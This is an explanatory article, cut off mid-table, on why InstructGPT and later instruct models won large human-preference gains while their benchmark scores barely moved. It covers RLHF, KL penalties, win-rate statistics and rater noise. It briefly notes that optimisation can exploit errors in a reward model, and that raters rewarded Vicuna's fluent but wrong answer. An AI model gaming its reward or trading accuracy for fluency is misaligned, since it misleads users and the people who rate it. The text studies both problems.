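# Flat benchmark scores and large preference gains when base language models became instruct models

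## What are base models, instruct models, benchmark scores and preference scores?

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and the chatbots that the public uses are instruct models. A well-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 and built from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). On standard language tests, the further training changed scores little on average, and some scores fell. But human raters strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when the answers came from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Test performance and raters' preferences are measured in quite different ways.

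### From continuing text to following instructions

A base model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in a given text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers train the model on existing text, adjusting its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Formally, they minimise the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. More than four-fifths of that text came from web pages, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia.

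This objective doesn't refer to a user who wants something, so an instruction typed into a base model is just more text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, gives an example in which the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more assignments of the same type, such as writing a story about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, or one about a young man's adventure in a distant era. This is a reasonable continuation, since such a sentence on a web page could easily belong to a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT started telling the story, with a frog who is lost and exhausted. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the difference, but they did not cherry-pick the outputs. Fortune (2022) described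 the same behavior in English, saying that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing phrases similar to the request.

OpenAI's remedy had three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote the answers they would want to see, for about 13,000 prompts that came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these examples. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
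2. **A reward model.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. It then trained a second network to give every answer a number, r, such that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a person would choose:

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, A's predicted chance of winning is 50%, and if A's reward is about 1.1 higher, it is 75%.
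3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Steps 2 and 3 together are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and hard optimisation against it can turn up answers that score well and that people would dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The quantity that PPO maximises, for an answer y to a prompt x, is

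r(x, y) − β × log( p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) )

where p_RL is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_SFT is the probability under the SFT model, and β was 0.02. Take an answer of 100 tokens, each of which has become twice as likely as it was under the SFT model. The penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.39. By the formula in step 2, a reward advantage of 1.39 corresponds to winning 80% of comparisons. So the new answer has to be one that raters would pick four times in five over an unpenalised alternative, by the reward model's estimate, merely to break even.

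OpenAI trained two variants, labelled "PPO" and "PPO-ptx". The PPO variant did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. A drop in benchmark performance caused by training a model to behave as people want is called an alignment tax. PPO-ptx removed much of this tax by mixing updates on GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. "InstructGPT" refers to the PPO-ptx models.

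Other developers have varied the recipe. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic skipped the demonstration stage and relied on reinforcement learning, after a light preparatory step that they compare to prompting. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one kind of preference fine-tuning, a family that also includes methods that train directly on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the original pipeline as the canonical one before turning to its successors. The term "instruct model" covers the products of all these recipes, so differences between companies' results may partly reflect differences in training method.

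### How a benchmark produces a score

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that a program can check. Three appear often in this literature. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sensible ending to a short description of an everyday scene. In DROP, it reads a passage and answers questions that require some counting or comparing. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

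On multiple-choice tasks the program can compare likelihoods. One HellaSwag item describes people water-skiing behind a boat and offers four endings, such as the boat slowing down and the couple falling on a rock surface. The program appends each ending to the description in turn, reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, and averages the logarithms:

score(ending) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | description and earlier tokens of the ending)

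The ending with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Without averaging over the n tokens, longer endings would tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. For a few benchmarks, the GPT-3 researchers instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", to correct for phrases that are common everywhere. Under either method the model writes no text, which matters a lot when comparing base and instruct models.

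Other tasks require the model to generate text. For DROP, the InstructGPT researchers gave the model a passage of census figures and asked which age group had the second most people. They let it write until the first line break and compared the result with the stored answer, "25 to 44". They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the stored answer) and recall (the share of the stored answer's words that the model produced) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A reply of "25 to 44" gets 1. A reply of "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is also correct, but it gets 0.6 on a plain word count because only three of its seven words match.

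Scores also depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the task and no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that learning from examples in the prompt can be seen as a form of pattern completion, which a base model's training prepares it for. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The model's parameters, and any facts stored in them, were the same in all three runs, so the 6.9-point difference between no examples and several came from the prompt.

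### How preferences become a number

In a preference test, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, so the test needs no stored answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The raters may be paid contractors, as in OpenAI's study, or volunteers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type any question, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote before learning which model wrote each reply. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people.

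With two models the win rate is the whole result. With fifty, many pairs will have met rarely or never, and one needs a way to put them all on a common scale. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength β_i and assumes that

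P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

This formula is the same as the reward model's, except that it compares whole models instead of single answers. A statistician finds the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_i − R_j)/400)

One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Solving for the difference in ratings turns any win rate p into an Elo gap:

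Elo gap = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

At a win rate of 50%, the odds p / (1 − p) are 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the gap is 0 points. At 75%, the odds are 3, log10 3 is 0.477, and the gap is about 191 points. Converting a gap into a win rate, *GenAI Arena* (2024) calculates that a model rated 1200 should beat one rated 1100 about 64% of the time. Similar increases in win rate add more points near the extremes. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while moving from 90% to 99% adds more than 400.

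In chess, Elo ratings change after every game, and some evaluations of language models have copied this. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), for example, updates ratings by up to 32 points per comparison. The drawback is that the result can depend on the order of the votes (*SciArena*, 2025). Chiang and colleagues moved their site from running Elo scores to a Bradley-Terry fit because it gives better statistical estimates. Many leaderboards that advertise "Elo" now show Bradley-Terry strengths on a chess-like scale.

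An Elo gap has meaning only within the pool of models and raters that produced it. The Bradley-Terry formula also makes the fairly strong assumption that a single number per model is enough. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the two 3-to-1 odds multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Actual results may differ, because raters might choose A over B for accuracy and B over C for tone. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and compute their error bars by a method that stays valid in large samples even when the assumption is false.

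A more important limitation for judging InstructGPT is that a win rate measures how often raters chose a model's answer, but not how much better the answer was. A 75% win rate, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 191 points, could come from a slight improvement that most people notice, or from a huge improvement on half of the prompts and no improvement on the rest, where raters chose each model equally often.

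### What a model can do, what it does, and what raters like

In another example from the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 had some ability to do a task, but a plain request did not reliably bring it out. The prompt contained a short program for computing binomial coefficients and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as though it were writing an exam. The researchers report that GPT-3 does answer this question about half of the time, and that it can handle such tasks in general with more careful prompting, so judging it on that output alone would understate its ability to answer questions about code.

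Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, fine-tuning or tools. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that one way to think about training GPT-3 to follow instructions is that it "unlocks" capabilities the model already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. OpenAI argues that this training had limited room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. That makes elicitation a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it, since a small amount of training can still instil new habits.

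Preference scores measure which answers raters like, and raters can like an answer that contains an error. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an MMLU question to LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, an instruct model built from it. The question asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, and both models correctly answered that the money supply increases. The follow-up asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, standing in for a human rater, judged Vicuna's answer relevant and accurate. But Vicuna had written that the purchases may raise the interest on mortgages and car loans, when the standard textbook effect of bond purchases is to raise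 bond prices and lower interest rates.

Vicuna's answer was still far better than LLaMA's and surely deserved to be preferred, but preferring it also meant rewarding a fluent mistake. Somebody deciding whether to wait before taking out a mortgage would have enjoyed reading Vicuna's reply and come away with the direction wrong. Zheng and colleagues regard human preference as a direct measure of a chatbot's utility. This example is a reason to distinguish preference from usefulness, meaning how much ordinary users get done with a model on their own tasks.

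## What did the InstructGPT study find?

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions on prompts from OpenAI's customers, where contractors compared the models' answers, and on public benchmarks, which a program scored.

### Models, prompts and raters

The researchers compared plain GPT-3 with an SFT model, a PPO model and a PPO-ptx model at each of three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B). They also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a fixed block of text that makes a base model more likely to follow the instruction after it. Two of the researchers competed to write this prefix. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and picked his two best attempts, and they used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

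The test prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers typed text and saw a model's reply. The researchers split the prompts by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training data and the test set. The test set holds 3,196 prompts, and half of them are no longer than 49 tokens. To avoid exposing real prompts, the researchers made up similar examples, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

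This test set probably favours InstructGPT. Customers had sent these prompts to an early instruct model, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations only, so they wrote instructions. GPT-3 users had learned to write text for the model to complete. One of the researchers' examples of a GPT-3 prompt is a heading about baby names for a boy, followed by "1. Alfred", "2. Theo" and a bare "3." for the model to fill in. The researchers acknowledge the likely bias and ran a second evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

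About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and did the main evaluation. OpenAI chose them partly by testing how often they agreed with the researchers about which answers were better. Among the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis (22% each) and Americans (17%). About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

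In the final evaluation, raters followed written instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and to put truth and harmlessness first on most tasks. They could still choose an answer that was much more helpful but slightly less truthful, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical advice. In borderline cases, they were supposed to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. During training, helpfulness to the user had come first. If that mismatch had any effect, it probably made the final evaluation a little harder for InstructGPT.

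The raters had not written the prompts and did not know what the customers wanted the answers for. They had to infer each customer's intention from the prompt and skip prompts that were too unclear. A high win rate therefore means that InstructGPT did what the raters thought the customers wanted.

For the main comparison, the researchers measured every model's win rate against the 175B SFT model. They chose this model because its performance was near the middle of the group, and an opponent that almost always won or almost always lost would have made it hard to tell the other models apart. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and those scores largely followed the same order as the win rates.

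### What the raters preferred

At every model size, the raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. From worst to best, the order was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, the SFT model, and the PPO models. Mixing in GPT-3's original training text, as PPO-ptx does, made little difference to the ratings. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline, while versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks won fewer than 30%.

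*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports head-to-head comparisons. Raters preferred 175B InstructGPT to 175B GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to 175B GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix in 71 ± 4% (95% confidence intervals). Intervals of that width correspond to roughly 500 independent comparisons for each pair of models, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain either result.

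In the study's most quoted finding, raters preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of 175B GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. The researchers report that this was also true when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prefix.

Later accounts sometimes merge these findings. *How InstructGPT is trained* (2025), a blog post that explains the method, gives 85% as the 1.3B model's win rate over 175B GPT-3, but that figure is for the 175B InstructGPT model. The researchers give no percentage for the 1.3B model against 175B GPT-3. They support the claim that people preferred the smaller model with a chart of each model's win rate against the SFT baseline, in which 1.3B InstructGPT has a higher win rate than 175B GPT-3.

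The mistake matters because the two comparisons measure different things. The 85% figure compares models of the same size that differ only in training, so it measures the effect of fine-tuning at a given size. The comparison between the 1.3B InstructGPT model and the 175B GPT-3 sets the benefit of fine-tuning against the benefit of a much larger network. The 1.3B model's win rate in that comparison was probably below 85%, because it did less well against the SFT baseline than the 175B InstructGPT model did, but the researchers report no direct measurement. The chart compares the small InstructGPT model and the large GPT-3 only with the SFT baseline, so a direct comparison could come out somewhat differently if raters valued different things when judging each model against that baseline.

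An example from the paper's appendix illustrates the kind of choice raters faced. The prompt contains a news passage about US unemployment claims in September 2020 and asks for two bullet points, one giving evidence of a positive trend in the job market and the other of a negative trend, with detailed rules about dashes, capitals and full stops. GPT-3 wrote no bullet points and instead continued the article, adding statistics that aren't in the passage and quoting an economist it doesn't mention. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points in the requested format, but the first claimed that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, when according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed. Most raters would presumably still choose InstructGPT's answer, since it at least attempts the task.

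InstructGPT made other simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, before noting that no hard scientific evidence supports them. It also hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer, and it did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Its outputs could still be preferred to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons because GPT-3 often didn't do the task at all.

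### Checks on the preference result

A second group of contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers hired them from the same companies to check whether InstructGPT had simply learned the first group's tastes. The second group had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test.

As a second check, the researchers split the original contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of the excluded group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. The drop of about three points means that most of what the reward models had learned also applied to other contractors. But both checks used only paid contractors from two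 companies, who followed OpenAI's instructions. The researchers call the test with new contractors preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more study.

Raters also preferred the InstructGPT models on prompts written for GPT-3, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than they had on the instruction-style prompts. So the advantage doesn't come only from testing GPT-3 on prompts it was never meant to handle.

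Raters often disagreed with one another. When two of the original contractors judged the same pair of answers, they made the same choice 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The new contractors agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. These rates seem normal for the task, since OpenAI researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

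This has a consequence for reading the 85%. Suppose that one answer in every pair is the better one, and that each rater independently picks it with the same probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 72.6% gives q of about 0.84. Under this assumption, a model that gave the better answer to every prompt would win only about 84% of comparisons, because individual raters would sometimes choose the other answer. The assumption is crude, since raters surely disagree more about two similar answers than about an answer and a non-answer, so the real ceiling for InstructGPT against GPT-3 was probably higher. But some of GPT-3's 15% win rate must come from noise in the ratings, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 gave the better answer to 15% of the prompts.

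The study measured its win rates on research models that differed a little from the ones the public used. OpenAI noted at the time that its customers had updated versions of InstructGPT, which it had trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

### How the benchmark scores changed

The benchmark evaluation included eight standard language tasks. In addition to HellaSwag and DROP, they were:

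- **WSC**, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry", the answer is Joan.
- **RTE**, short for Recognizing Textual Entailment, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage. One passage says that magnetic-levitation trains appear technically ready for commercial use, and the model must decide whether one can conclude that they are in commercial use.
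- **SST**, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which asks whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative.
- **QuAC**, a series of linked questions about a paragraph.
- **SQuADv2**, single questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer.
- **French to English**, translation of 1,500 sentences, which the researchers scored with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

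The table below shows the 175B models' scores from the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, on a common scale from 0 to 100. The first four tasks use accuracy, the next three use F1, and translation uses BLEU. The few-shot prompts contained 15 extra examples for most tasks, four extra passages with questions for SQuADv2 and DROP, and two extra paragraphs for QuAC.

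| Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | PPO-ptx, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | PPO, few-shot | PPO-ptx, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST | 89.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
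| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Simple average | 58.9 | 52.6 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 56.1 | 64.8 |

Plain PPO lowered GPT-3's scores by an average of about 6.4 points with zero-shot prompts and 7.0 with few-shot prompts. The largest drop was about 21 points, on zero-shot SQuADv2. For PPO-ptx, the model that OpenAI called InstructGPT, the average change was −1.2 points zero-shot and +1.6 few-shot. The paper does not report these averages, which are calculated from its table. They mix three kinds of score and weight every task equally, even though RTE has 277 questions and SQuADv2 has nearly 12,000. They are still good enough to show that no benchmark change was close in size to the preference gain.

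The average change for PPO-ptx was small, but two individual changes were large. Its zero-shot DROP score was 15.2, down almost half from GPT-3's 27.5. With four worked passages in the prompt, it scored 33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3, which narrowed the gap from about 12 points to 2. The zero-shot loss was present before any reinforcement learning, since the 175B SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP zero-shot and 35.9 few-shot.

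RTE scores instead rose, from 61.4 to 76.5 with few-shot prompts. This was the largest gain in the table, but GPT-3's RTE scores were unusually low. Guessing on a yes-or-no task gets about 50%, and 175B GPT-3 scored only 56.3% zero-shot. With few-shot prompts, it did worse than the 6B version of GPT-3, which scored 68.2%. Some of InstructGPT's gain on RTE may therefore reflect a poor result for one base model. Without RTE, the average change for PPO-ptx is −2.9 points zero-shot and −0.3 few-shot.

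Several of the other differences are too small to interpret. WSC has 104 questions, so each drop of about one point in the table is one more wrong answer. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its gains of 2.6 and 2.9 points are much less likely to be due to chance. The researchers name DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as the tasks on which PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3. For SQuADv2, this is true only with zero-shot prompts, since the few-shot scores are nearly equal.

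### The 1.3B model against 175B GPT-3

If raters preferred the small InstructGPT model because it had somehow caught up with 175B GPT-3 in ability, the benchmarks ought to show it. They don't. These are the few-shot scores:

| Task | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B PPO-ptx | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| WSC | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 |
| SST | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
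| QuAC | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| Simple average | 51.0 | 51.0 | 63.1 |

The small InstructGPT model scored lower than 175B GPT-3 on all eight tasks with both few-shot and zero-shot prompts. The average gap was about 12 points few-shot and about 11 points zero-shot. The widest few-shot gap was 23 points, on HellaSwag. The small model's average few-shot score was within a tenth of a point of that of 1.3B GPT-3, the model OpenAI had made it from.

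On these tasks, the 1.3B InstructGPT model still performed like a 1.3B model. Raters nevertheless preferred its answers to those of a model that scored higher on all eight, which makes this the study's clearest case of preferences and scores diverging. In the 175B comparison, preferences moved a lot and scores hardly moved, so a real gain in ability may have been too small for these benchmarks to detect. That explanation is hard to apply to the 1.3B model, which scored 12 points below the model it was compared with.

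### Exceptions: summaries and truthfulness

The small model did beat 175B GPT-3 on a few of the study's automatic scores, including one for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers scored the models' summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. The 1.3B PPO-ptx model scored 21.4, 175B GPT-3 scored 19.6 and 175B PPO-ptx scored 22.0.

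It's unclear which summaries these numbers describe. In the published table, the twelve scores for the news articles are identical to the last digit to the twelve for the Reddit posts. Two datasets with different texts and sizes would almost never produce identical scores, so somebody probably copied one row over the other. The scores also seem to be a weak measure of ability, since the 6B and 175B versions of GPT-3 scored almost the same (19.7 and 19.6).

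The other exception was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers used specially trained language models to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The share of answers that are both is a more demanding score than truth alone, because "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. With a standard prompt of six questions and answers, this share rose from 25.1% for 175B GPT-3 to 68.9% for 175B PPO-ptx. The 1.3B PPO-ptx model scored 28.5%, slightly higher than 175B GPT-3.

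These would be very large gains for a capability benchmark, but they depend on the automatic judges. When people rated the answers, the improvement was small but statistically significant. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. The introduction to the first version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* said that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but the NeurIPS version says only "more often".

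The automatic and human results on TruthfulQA conflict for the 1.3B model. Automatic judges scored 1.3B PPO-ptx at 28.5% and GPT-3 of the same size at 19.3%, but human raters found PPO-ptx slightly worse. Its lead over 175B GPT-3 also depended on the prompt. Both models scored 24.2% when the researchers combined the six examples with an instruction to answer literally and avoid common myths. TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that the 1.3B model had overtaken the 175B model at anything.

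The researchers also tested for toxic language by having the models continue 5,000 sentence openings and rating the continuations with an automatic toxicity scorer. With no instruction, 175B GPT-3 and 175B InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) had nearly the same average toxicity score, 0.231 and 0.234. When instructed to continue politely and respectfully, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and InstructGPT scored 0.196. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, they scored 0.285 and 0.400. InstructGPT's toxicity thus changed much more with the instruction, in both directions, a difference that an average over the three conditions would have hidden.

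### How PPO-ptx reduced the losses

The researchers first noticed the alignment tax in early reinforcement-learning runs, when scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a term for ordinary text to the quantity that plain PPO maximises:

E[ r(x, y) − β × log( p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × E[ log p_RL(z) ]

The first part is the same as in plain PPO, averaged over customer prompts x and the model's answers y. The new second part is averaged over passages z from GPT-3's original training data. It is higher when the model gives those passages a higher probability, which was the goal of GPT-3's original training. The number γ sets how much the second part counts. Plain PPO has γ = 0, and the researchers used 27.8 for PPO-ptx.

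For each small batch, the training program calculates one change to the parameters that would increase the reward and another that would improve the prediction of ordinary text, then applies a weighted sum of the two. The second change counteracts any part of the first that would damage the model's general grasp of text. OpenAI used eight passages of ordinary text for every answer the model wrote in training, or about two million passages in all, which doubled the training time. With four passages per answer, the model often still got worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. Using 32 seemed to give slightly better human ratings but made training several times slower.

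The researchers chose γ by trying a range of values on the 1.3B model. At 20 or above, the regressions on DROP and SQuADv2 disappeared. Higher values also lowered the model's reward, but human ratings barely depended on the exact setting. Even with this protection, when the researchers trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its scores on both tasks fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, increasing β, the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They tested values of β up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual 0.02. At 2.0, the penalty of 1.39 for the 100-token answer in the earlier example becomes about 139, far more than any plausible gain in reward from a better answer. The model's reward dropped sharply,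 as expected, but its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't return to GPT-3's level.

The researchers also tried a penalty that measured drift from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model, and the results were similar. They tested this because the SFT model had already moved away from GPT-3, so staying close to it could preserve any losses from that change.

A more likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the answers the model writes to customers' prompts. All of a model's abilities share the same parameters, so a change that barely affects a reply to a customer may still affect how the model translates a French sentence or answers a question about census figures. The penalty isn't computed on such texts, whereas a random sample of web pages and books contains many like them. The researchers similarly conclude that the original training data is critical to keeping the base model's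 capabilities.

The penalty was still useful for its original purpose of stopping the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Human ratings were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with no penalty or at β = 2. Raising the penalty to protect benchmark scores would have lost much of what the raters liked, and the scores would still have been below GPT-3's.

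## Did later models show the same pattern?

Later models partly showed the same pattern. In studies that included a preference test, the judges again favoured the instruct models. Benchmark scores stayed flat mainly when the models were large and saw worked examples before each question. Scores often rose or fell a lot when the models were small or the tests gave no examples.

### Anthropic's models in 2022

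About a month after OpenAI released the InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues published a similar comparison for seven sizes of Anthropic's language model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy before and after RLHF on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, several sets of school science questions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

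RLHF lowered the small models' scores, which the researchers describe as a severe alignment tax. At 13B and 52B, RLHF raised average zero-shot accuracy and left few-shot accuracy about the same. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the large models didn't improve. Tests on small models alone would have suggested that RLHF damages a model's abilities, so the researchers warn against extrapolating from them. Size may not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had collected its human feedback on conversations with 52B models, and the training data probably suited the large models better.

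Size also can't explain why Anthropic's large models did better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's 175B model lost points on average until OpenAI mixed in GPT-3's original training text, a step that Anthropic skipped. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's largest losses were on reading comprehension and translation, where the model has to write out an answer, and Anthropic's benchmarks included no translation and no questions about a supplied paragraph. But both companies tested on HellaSwag, where OpenAI's plain PPO model dropped by three or four points and Anthropic's large models improved, so the training recipe or how the questions were posed must have mattered too.

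Bai and colleagues also tested programming with HumanEval, a benchmark that gives a model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, then runs the code the model writes. They took models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training on ordinary conversations. Although the human feedback contained almost no code, RLHF modestly improved the 52B model's score, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or as many as 100. RLHF generally lowered the scores of smaller models. The researchers got a slightly larger gain at 52B by putting a couple of coding examples in the prompt of the model that had not had RLHF.

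In the preference test, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They clearly preferred the RLHF models to a 52B model that Anthropic had trained to behave as though a set of sample conversations with a helpful assistant came before every chat. The closest match in OpenAI's study is therefore InstructGPT's 71% win rate against GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, rather than its 85% against plain GPT-3. A raw base model would presumably have lost by more.

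The crowdworkers' judgments were also noisy, agreeing with those of Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. They preferred the best RLHF model's responses to those of professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution against reading much into that, since many of the writers' prompts were open-ended questions that were easy for a model to answer well.

### Flan-PaLM and HELM

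Google's Flan-PaLM, from late 2022, is the best-known case of an instruct model that scored clearly higher than its base model on benchmarks, including MMLU and several others. Google's researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a large base model, on a big collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. They kept the benchmarks out of the training collection, but many of the training tasks had the same form, in which a question or passage is followed by a short answer that is right or wrong.

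InstructGPT was instead trained on prompts from customers who mostly wanted text such as stories, ideas and rewritten paragraphs. Raters much preferred it to the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language tasks. It seems that training on short-answer tasks raises scores on short-answer tests, while training on demonstrations and rankings of full replies raises preference scores.

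HELM, a Stanford project that tested many companies' models under common conditions, also ranked instruct models near the top for accuracy in 2022. That ranking is much weaker evidence that instruction training raises scores, because the models were built on different base models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which did very well, came from a newer base model than the original GPT-3 and that base model had also been trained on code. Its lead over GPT-3 therefore combines the effects of a better base model and instruction training. Separating the two effects requires comparing the base and instruct versions of the same model.

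### GPT-4's exam results in 2023

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the model after RLHF. The table shows exams with some of the largest changes, and one exam with far more questions than the others.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
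| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school maths competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| USNCO (chemistry olympiad, local round) | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| MKSAP (self-assessment for physicians) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
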